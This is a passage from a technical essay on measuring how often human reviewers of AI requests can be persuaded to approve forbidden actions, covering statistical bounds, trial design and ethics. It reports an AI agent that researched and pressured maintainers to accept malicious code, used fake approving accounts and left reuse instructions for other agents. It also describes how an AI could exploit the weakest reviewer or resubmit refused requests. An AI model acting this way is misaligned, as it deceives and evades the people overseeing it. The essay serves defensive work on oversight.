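The agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project researched the project's maintainers before pressuring one of them. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent considered returning under a new identity. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and that later agents followed those instructions. Agents could pass on what they learn about individual reviewers in the same way. AISI does not report that the agent that researched the maintainers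 compared them and chose the most lenient, so its findings are evidence that agents study their reviewers, but not that they can pick out the weakest.

An AI that can try another reviewer after each refusal doesn't need to be able to identify the weakest one, because it will reach that person sooner or later.

### A bound on the weakest of six

In the six-reviewer example, thirty refusals put the average failure rate below 9.5%. The weakest reviewer, whoever that is, faced only five attacks, so the upper bound on that person's rate is

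1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45, or 45%

The company doesn't need to raise this bound to account for having six reviewers, any of whom could be weak but lucky. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, would divide the 5% risk of error equally among the six and raise the bound to 62%. But suppose one reviewer fails more than 45% of the time. That person resists all five attacks less than 5% of the time, and the other five reviewers can only make a clean test less likely. Since the company makes its claim only if all six pass, it would wrongly make that claim less than 5% of the time.

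Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for products that must meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric that has to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. A buyer who tests each property at the full 5% level, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, has at most a 5% risk of accepting bad fabric, even if the properties are related. The risk is highest when one property just misses its standard and the others are excellent. Similarly, a pool with five perfect reviewers and one who fails 45% of the time would pass the five-attack test 5% of the time, whereas a pool of six such weak reviewers would almost never pass.

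A test this demanding also rejects many good pools. To bound the weakest reviewer's failure rate at 10%, each of the six needs 29 trials without a failure, or 174 in total. Bounding the average failure rate at 10% takes only 29 in total. Six reviewers who each fail 1% of the time would get through all 174 trials without a failure only 17% of the time.

The 45% bound also applies to an AI that asks every reviewer in turn. If all six reviewers faced the same five attacks, each attack failed to get a yes from anyone in the pool. Five such failures put an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next attack gets a yes from at least one reviewer.

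If a company has 300 reviewers and one of them approves everything, a random sample of six misses that person 98% of the time. The company can bound its worst reviewer's failure rate only by testing every reviewer.

### When some reviewers have failed

Suppose instead that reviewer C wrongly approves two of the five requests and the other five reviewers refuse all of theirs. The company can still bound the weakest reviewer's failure rate by taking the largest of the six individual upper bounds, which is C's 81%. This needs no correction, because the weakest reviewer's own bound is too low at most 5% of the time, and the largest of the six is at least as high.

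The company needs the corrected bound of 62% if it uses the results to clear individual reviewers. Suppose it wants to say that the five reviewers with clean records each fail less than 45% of the time. If all six really failed 45% of the time, there would be a 26% chance that at least one had a clean record and was wrongly cleared. The all-clean case didn't need the correction because the company cleared either everyone or no one, but here each weak reviewer has a separate chance of being cleared by luck.

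The company might also want to say that reviewer C is bad. The ordinary lower bound for two failures in five trials is 7.6%. If all six reviewers had a failure rate just below that, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of them failed twice or more, and the company would report that person's rate as higher than it is. Correcting for the six reviewers lowers the bound to 3.0%, which is weak grounds for calling C bad.

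*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains why dividing up the risk of error works. It makes all the intervals correct at once at least 95% of the time, so the interval for the candidate that stands out is correct at least that often, however the results led to that choice. The paper's own method makes a smaller correction when one candidate is far ahead, but a lead that clear will be rare with five trials per candidate.

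### Errors in ranking reviewers

Suppose all six reviewers truly fail 10% of the time. Each has an 8.1% chance of failing at least twice in five trials, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − 0.081)^6 = 0.40

So a reviewer will look weak in four tests out of ten, even though all six have the same true failure rate. The worst record in such a pool averages a 28% failure rate, nearly three times the true rate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. One definition in *Valuing Winners* (2026) is the gap between the estimate for a selected option and that option's true average, which here is 18 percentage points.

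Rankings are least reliable when the true values are close together (*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, 2025), and they can be unreliable even in large studies. For example, an analysis in *csranks* (2024) found that the United Kingdom's true rank in mathematics in PISA, an international test of school pupils, could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

One method in *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) gives each candidate a Bonferroni-corrected interval and ranks one above another only if their intervals do not overlap. Suppose one of the six reviewers approved all five forbidden requests and another refused all five. Their exact intervals would run from 33% to 100% and from 0% to 67%. Because these overlap, the method could not rank even this pair until each reviewer had faced at least eight attacks. The method is cautious. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.008 for the same split,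 but that assumes the two people were chosen in advance, and the company would be choosing them from 15 possible pairs because of their results.

Schools and hospitals have ranked individuals using far more data and still made many mistakes. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* estimates that using pupils' test scores to compare a teacher with the average gives the wrong result about 35% of the time with one year of data and 25% with three.

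A weak performer can also look normal. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examines the death rates published for named surgeons in England's health service. A typical surgeon had 55 colon cancer operations on record, and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. If a surgeon's true death rate were three times that, the published figures would reveal it only about 20% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations. For thyroid surgery, where deaths are much rarer, a whole career would probably be too short to expose a surgeon with five times the average rate. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a record within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. The same applies to reviewers, since one who fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of refusing all five requests.

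Unequal numbers of trials make a ranking less reliable, because people with few trials tend to cluster at both ends. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* describes how the Gates Foundation gave about $1.7 billion to a project for splitting large schools into small ones. The foundation did so after noticing that small schools were unusually common among the best performers, but small schools were also unusually common among the worst.

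### Retesting the reviewer who looked weak

If C comes from the pool in which everyone fails 10% of the time, a second test will show a rate of about 10%, down from 40%. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because C's first record was partly bad luck. If C took a training course between the two tests, the course would appear to have worked very well. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that such a fall is easily mistaken for a programme's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group. A single suspect reviewer has no such group, so the company should retest C before any training.

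The company should also judge C on the new trials alone. Partial pooling would move C's estimate of 40% closer to the group's average, but new trials add evidence. The company named C before the new trials began, so their results need no correction for selection. Suppose C faces ten new attacks and passes if at most one succeeds.

| C's true failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 74% |
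| 20% | 38% |
| 40% | 5% |

Ten trials are therefore enough to recognise a very weak reviewer, but not to separate 10% from 20% with any confidence.

A large phishing dataset gives some idea of how well one failure predicts another. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns that a university ran on 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one email were about twice as likely to click on the next as people who had not (20.0% compared with 9.3%), but four out of five of them did not click again. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the next email was not a plain retest.

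Hydari and colleagues estimate that an earlier click itself raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points without their corrections. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. Their lower estimate supports that conclusion, but at the upper estimate the earlier click would account for more than half of the 11.6 points.

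The effect of a click also depended on the next email, and was about 4 points if that email used none of the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or authority, and 11 points if it used exactly the same ones. If the company retests C only with attacks like the two that worked, it will probably find more failures than it would with a fresh mix. The retest should therefore use the same range of attacks as the first test.

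### Two pools with nearly the same average

In pool A, all six reviewers fail 4% of the time. In pool B, five fail 0.5% of the time and one fails 20% of the time, so the average is 3.75%. Which pool is safer depends on how the AI reaches its reviewers.

| Threat | Chance of success in pool A | Chance of success in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| One request to a randomly assigned reviewer | 4% | 3.75% |
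| One request to a reviewer the AI chooses | 4% | 20% |
| One request that needs two randomly assigned signatures | 0.16% | 0.035% |
| Fifty requests, all to one randomly assigned reviewer | 87% | 35% |

Pool B is safer in every row except the second, where it is five times as dangerous.

The third row assumes that the two signers fail independently, which is unlikely if they hear the same argument. In pool B, the weak reviewer belongs to five of the 15 possible pairs, and each of those pairs fails 20% × 0.5%, or 0.1%, of the time. Each of the other ten pairs fails on one request in 40,000. Even if the AI chose both signers, it would succeed 0.1% of the time, still less often than in pool A.

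In the last row, every reviewer in pool A has an 87% chance of at least one failure in fifty requests, assuming a constant hazard. In pool B, the AI usually draws a strong reviewer, who has a 22% chance of failing at least once. If it draws the weak one, that reviewer is almost certain to fail at least once.

Assigning each of the fifty requests to a random reviewer would raise the figure for pool B from 35% to 85%, because the weak reviewer would almost certainly see several of them. The expected number of wrongful approvals is about 1.9 either way. Rotating reviewers therefore doesn't change pool B's expected loss if every mistake does the same amount of harm, but it is a bad idea if a single mistake would be ruinous.

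The six-reviewer test cannot tell these pools apart. The chance of thirty refusals in thirty trials is 29% for each of them.

Real pools can contain people as weak as the sixth member of pool B. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, and 4.1% of the emails led to a dangerous action such as entering a password. One person fell for six of the eight. Some employees saw warnings on the emails. If those who didn't had all been equally easy to fool, the chance that any of them would fall for six or more would have been about 2%.

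### Changing the assignment instead of the person

If a company with pool B removes its weak reviewer, the highest failure rate the AI can exploit falls from 20% to 0.5%. But the company first has to identify that reviewer, and with five trials each, the weak reviewer would have the worst record outright about 62% of the time. In a pool where everyone fails 10% of the time, removing the person with the worst record loses a reviewer without lowering the failure rate.

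Assigning requests at random lowers the AI's chance of success in pool B from 20% to 3.75%, and nobody has to identify the weak reviewer. Requiring a second signature lowers it further if reviewers fail independently. Both rules also work when the weakest reviewer changes because somebody is new, ill or overworked.

Random assignment only works if the AI can't resubmit a refused request to get a new reviewer. With ten random draws from pool B, it would get at least one approval 32% of the time, more often than with one request to the weak reviewer. A refusal therefore has to stay attached to the request so that later reviewers know about it. The AI might also wait for the weak reviewer's shift, or word the request so that it goes to that person's department.

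The AI has trouble ranking reviewers too. If it chose the member of pool B with the worst record after seeing only five attacks on each, it would succeed about 14% of the time rather than 20%. The worst-case reviewer's failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the AI can succeed by choosing its reviewer. An AI that has handled thousands of ordinary requests may come close to that limit if the reviewers who approve ordinary requests most readily are also the easiest to persuade.

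In *Phishing in Organizations*, changes that applied to everyone helped more than correcting individuals. Warnings on suspicious emails cut dangerous actions to about a third. Employees sent to a voluntary training page after a failure committed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 among those not sent there. Better training might work better, but this result is a reason to change the procedure before blaming the person.

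### From the threat to the measure

A company can choose its measure by asking who picks the reviewer, how many tries the AI gets, how long the AI and the reviewer interact, how many people must approve a request, and whether anyone can undo an approval.

The answers should come from what the system allows, which may be more than its designers intended. The most serious episode in AISI's test lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, so a ten-minute trial would not have represented it. One of the agent's fake accounts claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. A second approval adds no protection if the AI can supply it, so the company should count only approvers whose identity it has checked.

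If someone can undo a wrongful approval, it causes harm only if a later check also fails to catch it in time. The company can test that check separately by planting wrongful approvals and seeing whether anyone catches them. As with a technical barrier, the company can multiply the approver's failure rate by the check's only if the two don't tend to fail on the same attacks. If nobody can undo an approval, the company needs to estimate the chance of at least one failure over the whole time the system will be in use.

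If the AI can choose both signers from a pool of six, the company needs to estimate the joint failure rate of the worst of the 15 possible pairs. Testing every pair 59 times would take 885 committee trials.

The last column below gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 5%. These numbers hold if trials are independent and the company tests its own six reviewers equally often.

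| Feature of the threat | Measure | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system picks the reviewer at random, and the AI gets one try | Average failure rate | 59 in total |
| The AI picks the reviewer | Failure rate of the worst-case reviewer | 59 for each reviewer, 354 for six |
| The AI can ask all six in turn | Chance that at least one of them approves | 59 attacks on all six, 354 trials |
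| The AI gets fifty tries, each with a randomly assigned reviewer | Chance of at least one approval in fifty tries | 2,921 |
| The AI works with one reviewer for weeks | Chance of capture within that period | 59 full periods of contact, if the hazard is constant |
| A request needs two signatures | Joint failure rate | 59 committee trials, or 15 ordinary trials and 15 with a realistic staged first approval |
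| Someone can undo an approval | Failure rate × share of mistakes that nobody catches in time | 15 trials and 15 planted approvals |
| Nobody can undo an approval, and the company expects 100 attacks on randomly assigned reviewers | Chance of at least one approval in 100 attacks | 5,841 |

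## Designing a trial with few reviewers

Suppose a company can run sixty trials. If it allocates them in the right way, that is just enough to show that the average failure rate is no higher than 5%. Other allocations are better for answering other questions but much worse for this one.

### Dividing sixty trials

The company could test sixty people once each, twelve people five times or six people ten times. Assume that it picks the reviewers at random from several hundred, uses a new, randomly drawn attack in every trial, and sees no failures. In the table, r is the intraclass correlation, and the first row is calculated from the effective number of trials.

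| | 60 people, once each | 12 people, five times | 6 people, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the pool's average if r is 0.2 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Upper bound on the pool's average whatever r is | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |
| Upper bound on the weakest person tested | 95% | 45% | 26% |
| Attacks each person faces | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Testing sixty people once each is best for estimating the pool's average failure rate. Testing six people ten times each gives the lowest bound on the weakest person's failure rate, but only among those six. If a company has sixty reviewers and one of them approves half of all forbidden requests, testing everybody once has a 50% chance of catching that person in a failure. The chance falls to 19% with twelve people tested five times each and 10% with six people tested ten times each, because the weak reviewer is usually not in the sample. The company would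 still have to retest whoever failed.

To measure the effect of repeated contact, the company needs to test the same person many times. Suppose reviewers fail 2% of the time on their first five attacks and 20% of the time after that, because the AI has learned what persuades them. Testing sixty people once each, or twelve people five times each, would produce no failures 30% of the time, and neither test could reveal the later rise. Testing six people ten times each would almost certainly produce several failures.

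Splitting the trials between many people tested once and a few tested repeatedly doesn't help much. Suppose thirty people are tested once, three others are tested ten times each, and nobody fails. At 95% confidence, the thirty single tests give an upper bound of 9.5% on the pool's average failure rate, but with only three people tested repeatedly, as much as 63% of the pool could still fail at least once in ten attacks.

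The company has to design the trial around the threat. If the system assigns requests at random and the AI gets one try, the company should test many people once each. If the AI can choose among six reviewers, it should test all six as often as it can. If the AI will work with one person for weeks, it should follow a few people for weeks. A company with only six reviewers could enlarge the trial by adding employees in similar jobs, but the results would then partly describe people who don't approve requests.

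A control arm or a set of staged first approvals would use some of the same sixty trials. With so few trials, comparing two versions of a procedure is hardly possible. Before their phishing study, Ho and colleagues calculated that they would need 2,095 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

### Reviewers who already know the attack

A reviewer who has been debriefed after a staged attack may recognise the next one, and so no longer represents reviewers who have never been tested. If a company with twelve reviewers tests all of them this year, it will have no untested reviewers when it changes its AI model next year.

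A small company with twelve reviewers can choose six at random to test now and hold the other six back. If each tested reviewer gets one trial and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39%, compared with 22% if all twelve were tested. That is a large loss of precision. The reserve also becomes less useful if the tested reviewers tell the others about the trial. New employees provide fresh reviewers, but they may be easier or harder to persuade than experienced ones.

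Rotating the order of attacks makes better use of reviewers who face several. If every reviewer gets the strongest attack first and the weakest last, failures will become less frequent even if nobody learns anything. Varying the order between groups, as Ho and colleagues did, avoids this. A company with six reviewers and six attacks can have each reviewer face every attack once, with each attack used once a week. If an attack succeeds in its first week and never again, the reviewers have probably discussed it with each other.

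The company can also postpone the debrief until the last trial. Before then, it could tell a reviewer that an approved transfer had failed for technical reasons, similar to how the hospital showed its untrained group only an error page.

Until the debrief, a reviewer who has wrongly approved a staged request will go on approving real ones, perhaps for weeks, while the test team knows about the mistake. Somebody else should check that person's riskier approvals during this time. If the company can't arrange this discreetly, it should debrief the reviewer at once and give up the remaining trials.

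### When attacks are rare

People who expect a test pay more attention, and a test usually contains far more attacks than an ordinary week. A reviewer who refuses ten forbidden requests in a set of twenty might still miss a single forbidden request among a thousand.

Psychologists have studied this problem in people who search pictures, as airport baggage screeners do. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

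Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the result with people looking for tools among other objects. People missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. But a second group, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three frequencies. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but answered too quickly.

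That explanation doesn't cover every case, because in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that trained screeners also miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

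The effect may be even larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The average shift in threshold may be an overestimate, because small studies reported bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

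If sensitivity stays constant, a rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% means the threshold has risen by 0.95 standard deviations. Suppose reviewers miss 9.5% of attacks in a test where half the requests are attacks. If their threshold rises by the same amount when they return to normal work, they would miss 36%.

That figure is only an illustration, since the searchers spent seconds on each picture and reviewers can take minutes. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they were right, and most reviewers don't get such feedback. They also describe experiments in which people sorted single items into categories without feedback. In those, rarity had the opposite effect, leading people to count more things as targets. Judging one request at a time is arguably closer to sorting than to searching. But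 Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many ordinary prompts, so a company shouldn't assume its reviewers will become stricter.

### Hiding attacks among ordinary requests

The company can make the test more like real work by mixing staged attacks into the normal flow of requests at roughly the rate real attacks occur. The trial takes longer when staged attacks are rarer. If six reviewers together handle 120 requests a day and one request in fifty is a staged attack, sixty attacks take 25 working days. At one in a thousand, they take 500 working days, or about two years, and the company will probably have changed its model by then.

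Staged attacks also change how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added pictures with known targets to a search task in which real targets were rare, and told people after each added picture where the target was. In one experiment, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, people looked for two kinds of target, and detection did not improve for a kind that never appeared in the added pictures.

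A company that stages attacks for a month and then stops may therefore measure a lower failure rate than its reviewers will have afterwards. The reviewers may also improve only against attacks that resemble the staged ones.

One solution is to stage attacks permanently, so that trials and normal work take place under the same conditions. Many countries require this at airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. But immediate feedback conflicts with a delayed debrief. The airport system can draw on thousands of different images, while a company may have only a few good persuasive attacks, and explaining one to reviewers spoils it for later trials.

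The evidence that such programmes improve detection is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials does not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but a company should still check whether its reviewers refuse more legitimate requests once the staged attacks begin.

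### When to stop testing

A company that wants to announce an upper bound below 10% needs 29 trials with no failures, 46 with one failure or 61 with two. Suppose it doesn't choose one of these numbers in advance, but stops testing as soon as the upper bound falls below 10%. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, the announcement is false.

| Result that ends the test | Chance of ending here | Total risk of a false announcement |
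|---|---|---|
| No failures in 29 trials | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| One failure in 46 trials | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Two failures in 61 trials | 1.8% | 9.0% |

The test ends at 46 trials only if there is exactly one failure in the first 29 trials and then 17 refusals in a row. The probability of this is 29 × 0.1 × 0.9^45, or 2.5%. Each check alone would be wrong less than 5% of the time, but together the three are wrong 9.0% of the time. The risk grows with each further check, and a company that never gave up would be certain to make the false announcement eventually.

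Stopping early because of bad results is harmless if the company then makes no claim. If its plan requires 29 clean trials and a reviewer fails the fourth, it can end the test there and save 25 trials.

The simplest remedy is for the company to write down, before the first trial, how many trials it will run, which attacks it will use and what would justify excluding a result. If it wants three chances to stop, it can divide the 5% risk equally among them. The first check then requires 39 clean trials instead of 29.

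Fixed plans fail when a reviewer falls ill, a release date moves or the test upsets people. A confidence sequence, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, avoids this problem by giving a new bound after every trial. There is a 95% chance that all of these bounds are correct, so the company can stop at any time and for any reason.

We can construct one by imagining a bet. To test whether the failure rate could be 10%, the company starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the rate is really 2%. Each refusal multiplies the money by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, and each wrongful approval multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If the true rate is 10%, the bet is fair, because on average the money stays the same:

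0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that money in a fair bet of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, however long the betting continues. If the true failure rate is above 10%, the bet loses money on average, so the chance is still at most 1 in 20. Once the £1 has grown to £20, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

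| Failures so far | Trials needed with a fixed plan | Trials needed if the company may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 75 |

Being able to stop at any time requires about a quarter more trials. The company makes the same bet against every failure rate above 2%, which gives it an upper bound on the failure rate after each trial. After thirty refusals the bound is 11.3%, compared with 9.5% under a fixed plan. The company must choose the 2% before it starts, and the trials must still be independent. If it wants a bound for a larger pool of reviewers, it can bet only on each new reviewer's first trial.

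### Consent, deception and the limits they set

A staged attack deceives an employee at work, and failing the test can be embarrassing or frightening. The company needs some form of consent from the employee, but asking just before a trial would reveal the test.

The hospital announced its phishing tests but not their dates, which was a reasonable compromise. It also assured employees that the results would not affect their employment, and the outside researchers received only anonymous records. But employees who didn't see a training page got no debrief, which would be hard to justify in a trial where reviewers have long personal conversations with a manipulative AI.

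Asking reviewers for general consent months in advance is better for them than testing them by surprise. They should be able to decline without giving a reason and to stop a conversation that distresses them. If the company always runs such tests, reviewers also expect them during ordinary work, so knowing about the tests affects the results less.

Letting reviewers decline to take part makes the failure rate for the whole group less certain. Suppose two of eight reviewers decline and the other six each refuse all five attacks. The upper bound on the six reviewers' average failure rate is 9.5%. But if the two who declined might fail every time, the bound for all eight is 32%. Those who decline may also be the ones who feel most vulnerable to pressure.

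Anonymous records protect staff but make it impossible to identify the worst-case reviewer. A company that needs to know could have someone outside the reviewers' management chain keep the names. That person could recommend requiring a second signature on the reviewer's approvals or moving them to different work. Managers should not use the results to discipline reviewers or set their pay.

Ethics also limits how strong the attacks can be. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and they argue that experimenters cannot justify causing participants real harm. They used fictional charities, investment funds and food supplements, and told participants afterwards that these were made up. They left highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people to future work.

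A hostile AI could threaten a reviewer's family, use a medical secret or spend months building a false friendship, but a company can't try these attacks on its staff. Its upper bound on the failure rate therefore covers only the attacks it was willing to stage. Thirty refusals of polite, dishonest arguments give no bound on how often the same people would give in to blackmail. The company should handle the attacks it can't test by other means, such as technical barriers and a safe way for reviewers to report pressure.

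### What a report must state

Readers can check a bound only if they know how the company obtained it. A report on a trial must state:

- How many reviewers took part, how the company chose them, how many others it has and how many people declined.
- How many trials each reviewer completed, in what order and with what result.
- How many distinct attacks the company used, who or what wrote them, which reviewers faced which attack, and what the testers were not allowed to do.
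- Which version of which AI model carried out the attacks, with what instructions and on what dates.
- What reviewers knew about the test, whether they had been through an earlier debrief, what share of their requests were attacks, and whether anyone recognised one.
- The stopping rule, when the company wrote it down, and why testing actually ended.
- How many legitimate requests the reviewers refused, and out of how many.
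- Every excluded trial, with its result, the reason for leaving it out, and the bound with and without it. Ho and colleagues, for instance, report that a faulty setting quarantined nearly all the emails to one control group in each of two months, so they dropped those results. They also removed clicks from Microsoft's network, because its security software had been opening the links.

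## Learning more from each trial than approve or refuse

The report records a refusal whether the reviewer immediately dismissed a forbidden request or nearly approved it. If the company also recorded how close each reviewer came to approving, thirty refusals would give it thirty measurements of that closeness.

### Scoring near misses

Suppose that after each trial, the six reviewers rate how inclined they were to approve, from 0 to 100. The thirty scores average 25 with a standard deviation of 15, and the company believes that a reviewer approves once the score reaches 80. It can fit a curve to the scores and use the area under it above 80 as an estimate of the failure rate.

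The approval threshold of 80 is 55 points, or 3.67 standard deviations, above the average. If scores follow a normal curve, about 1 trial in 8,000 exceeds it. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but extreme values are more common. With the same average and standard deviation, it puts about 3 trials in 1,000 above 80, which is 27 times as many.

| Score | Share above it, normal curve | Share above it, heavier-tailed curve |
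|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 0.13% | 0.66% |
| 80 | 0.012% | 0.33% |

We can't tell from the trial which curve is right, because the curves nearly agree at 55 and few of the thirty scores will be higher than that. Even if the heavier-tailed curve is correct, there is an 82% chance that no score in the trial exceeds 70.

The result is uncertain even if the normal curve is correct. Thirty independent scores with a standard deviation of 15 are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 12 to 20. The failure rate would be about 1 in 440,000 at 12 and about 1 in 340 at 20. With this uncertainty included, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.25%. That is far below the 9.5% from counting refusals, but the improvement depends entirely on assuming a normal curve.

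Without an assumption about the shape of their distribution, the scores add very little. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of any distribution that can lie a given distance or more above its average. If the average is exactly 25 and the standard deviation is exactly 15, at most 6.9% of scores can be 80 or more. A pool in which 6.9% of trials score 80 and the rest score about 21 would have that average and standard deviation.

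The threshold of 80 is also a guess, because nobody approved anything. The company could ask reviewers for the same rating on ordinary requests and see at what rating they start to approve, although they may demand more certainty when the stakes are higher. If the true threshold is 70, the normal curve gives an approval rate of 1 in 740.

### What to score, and when

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from an AI persuader. They sorted 84 of the conversations into two groups. Belief moved towards the AI's side by an average of 4 points in one group of 44 people, and by 44 points in the other group of 40. A single bell curve fitted to everyone would peak at about 23 points, between the two groups, and could be badly wrong about the extremes.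 But the split is weak evidence that there are two kinds of people, because the sorting method would divide any sample into a low group and a high group if it were set to find two groups.

In the group that moved further, belief shifted most in the early messages and then partly drifted back. A score taken only at the end would miss some of that shift. The highest score during the conversation matters more than the last one, because a reviewer can press "approve" at any moment. But Moore and colleagues warn that asking people repeatedly can change how they respond, for instance by encouraging them to stick to earlier answers. Asking a reviewer after every message would also make it obvious that the conversation was a test.

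Researchers can also measure actions instead of ratings. In policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could say they would sign a petition, then write a statement supporting it. They could also give up part of a bonus in steps of 10%. For a reviewer, the steps might be opening the approval form, asking a colleague to agree, or approving a smaller version of the request. Actions are probably closer to approval than opinions are, since belief and behaviour did not always change together in those experiments.

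*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) recorded both whether people paid an AI that asked for money and how much they paid. Half of the 274 participants first took a tutorial in which they played a language model in training, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave less on average to an AI that stated no cause ($43 compared with $61) but more to a charity ($72 compared with $62). A yes-or-no result would have hidden this difference. The difference is only suggestive, because few people paid when the AI stated no cause and the tutorial may have changed which people paid.

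### Extrapolating from the highest scores

AI developers have a similar problem with rare failures. They can test a model on perhaps a thousand requests before release, but its users will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that would appear only at the larger scale.

For each request, they estimated the probability, p, that the model would give a harmful answer. This is possible even when the model refuses, because a developer can ask the same question hundreds of times or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly. They then converted each probability to a score:

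score = −log(−log p)

Among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this for many kinds of data. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it beyond them.

Suppose the strongest 1 request in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the strongest 1 in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. Then −log p, where p is the success rate, falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a reduction of one third. If each further tenfold increase in rarity reduces −log p by a third of its remaining value, the strongest 1 in 10,000 succeeds 4.6% of the time and the strongest 1 in 100,000 succeeds 13% of the time.

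They compared this with fitting a normal curve to all the scores, as in the six-reviewer example above. In tests on requests for dangerous information, both methods used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the most dangerous one among 10,000 to 90,000.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the most dangerous request | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
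| Average error for the share of highly dangerous requests | about 0.8 powers of ten | 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten |

An error of 0.8 powers of ten means being off by a factor of about six, while an error of 3.3 means being off by a factor of 2,000. The normal curve did badly because the ordinary requests, which make up most of the sample, largely determine its shape. Fitting the tail separately is clearly better, but the method has limits even for AI models. Ten scores are few enough for luck to matter, the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the later requests came from the same source as the earlier ones.

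Several things would have to hold before a company could use this method on people:

- Each attack needs a measurable probability of success. A reviewer remembers the first attempt, so nobody can repeat an attack on the same person a hundred times under the same conditions. The company would have to try it on many people or rely on ratings, and no one knows how to convert a rating into a probability.
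- The sample must be large enough to have a tail. The ten highest of thirty scores are simply the top third. They may also come mostly from one reviewer or one attack.
- Strong attacks must work in the same way as weak ones, only better. If a rare argument succeeds by an entirely different route, ordinary scores give no warning of it.
- Real attacks must resemble the staged ones. Jones and colleagues did not test opponents who adapt, and an AI that wants approval might well adapt.

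The hospital phishing trial comes closest to meeting the first condition, because thousands of employees received each lure. But it used only ten lures, so the ten highest scores would be the whole sample.

### Splitting a failure into stages

A company can also split a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. To approve a forbidden transfer, for example, a reviewer might have to accept a false claim that the legal department has cleared it, skip the check that would expose the lie, and then sign. The failure rate is

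P(accepts claim) × P(skips check, having accepted) × P(approves, having accepted and skipped)

If the test team only watches ordinary trials, few reviewers reach the last step. Suppose 12 of 30 accept the claim, three of those skip the check, and none of the three approves. The team then has only three people from whom to estimate the approval rate at the last step, and the upper bound on that rate is 63%.

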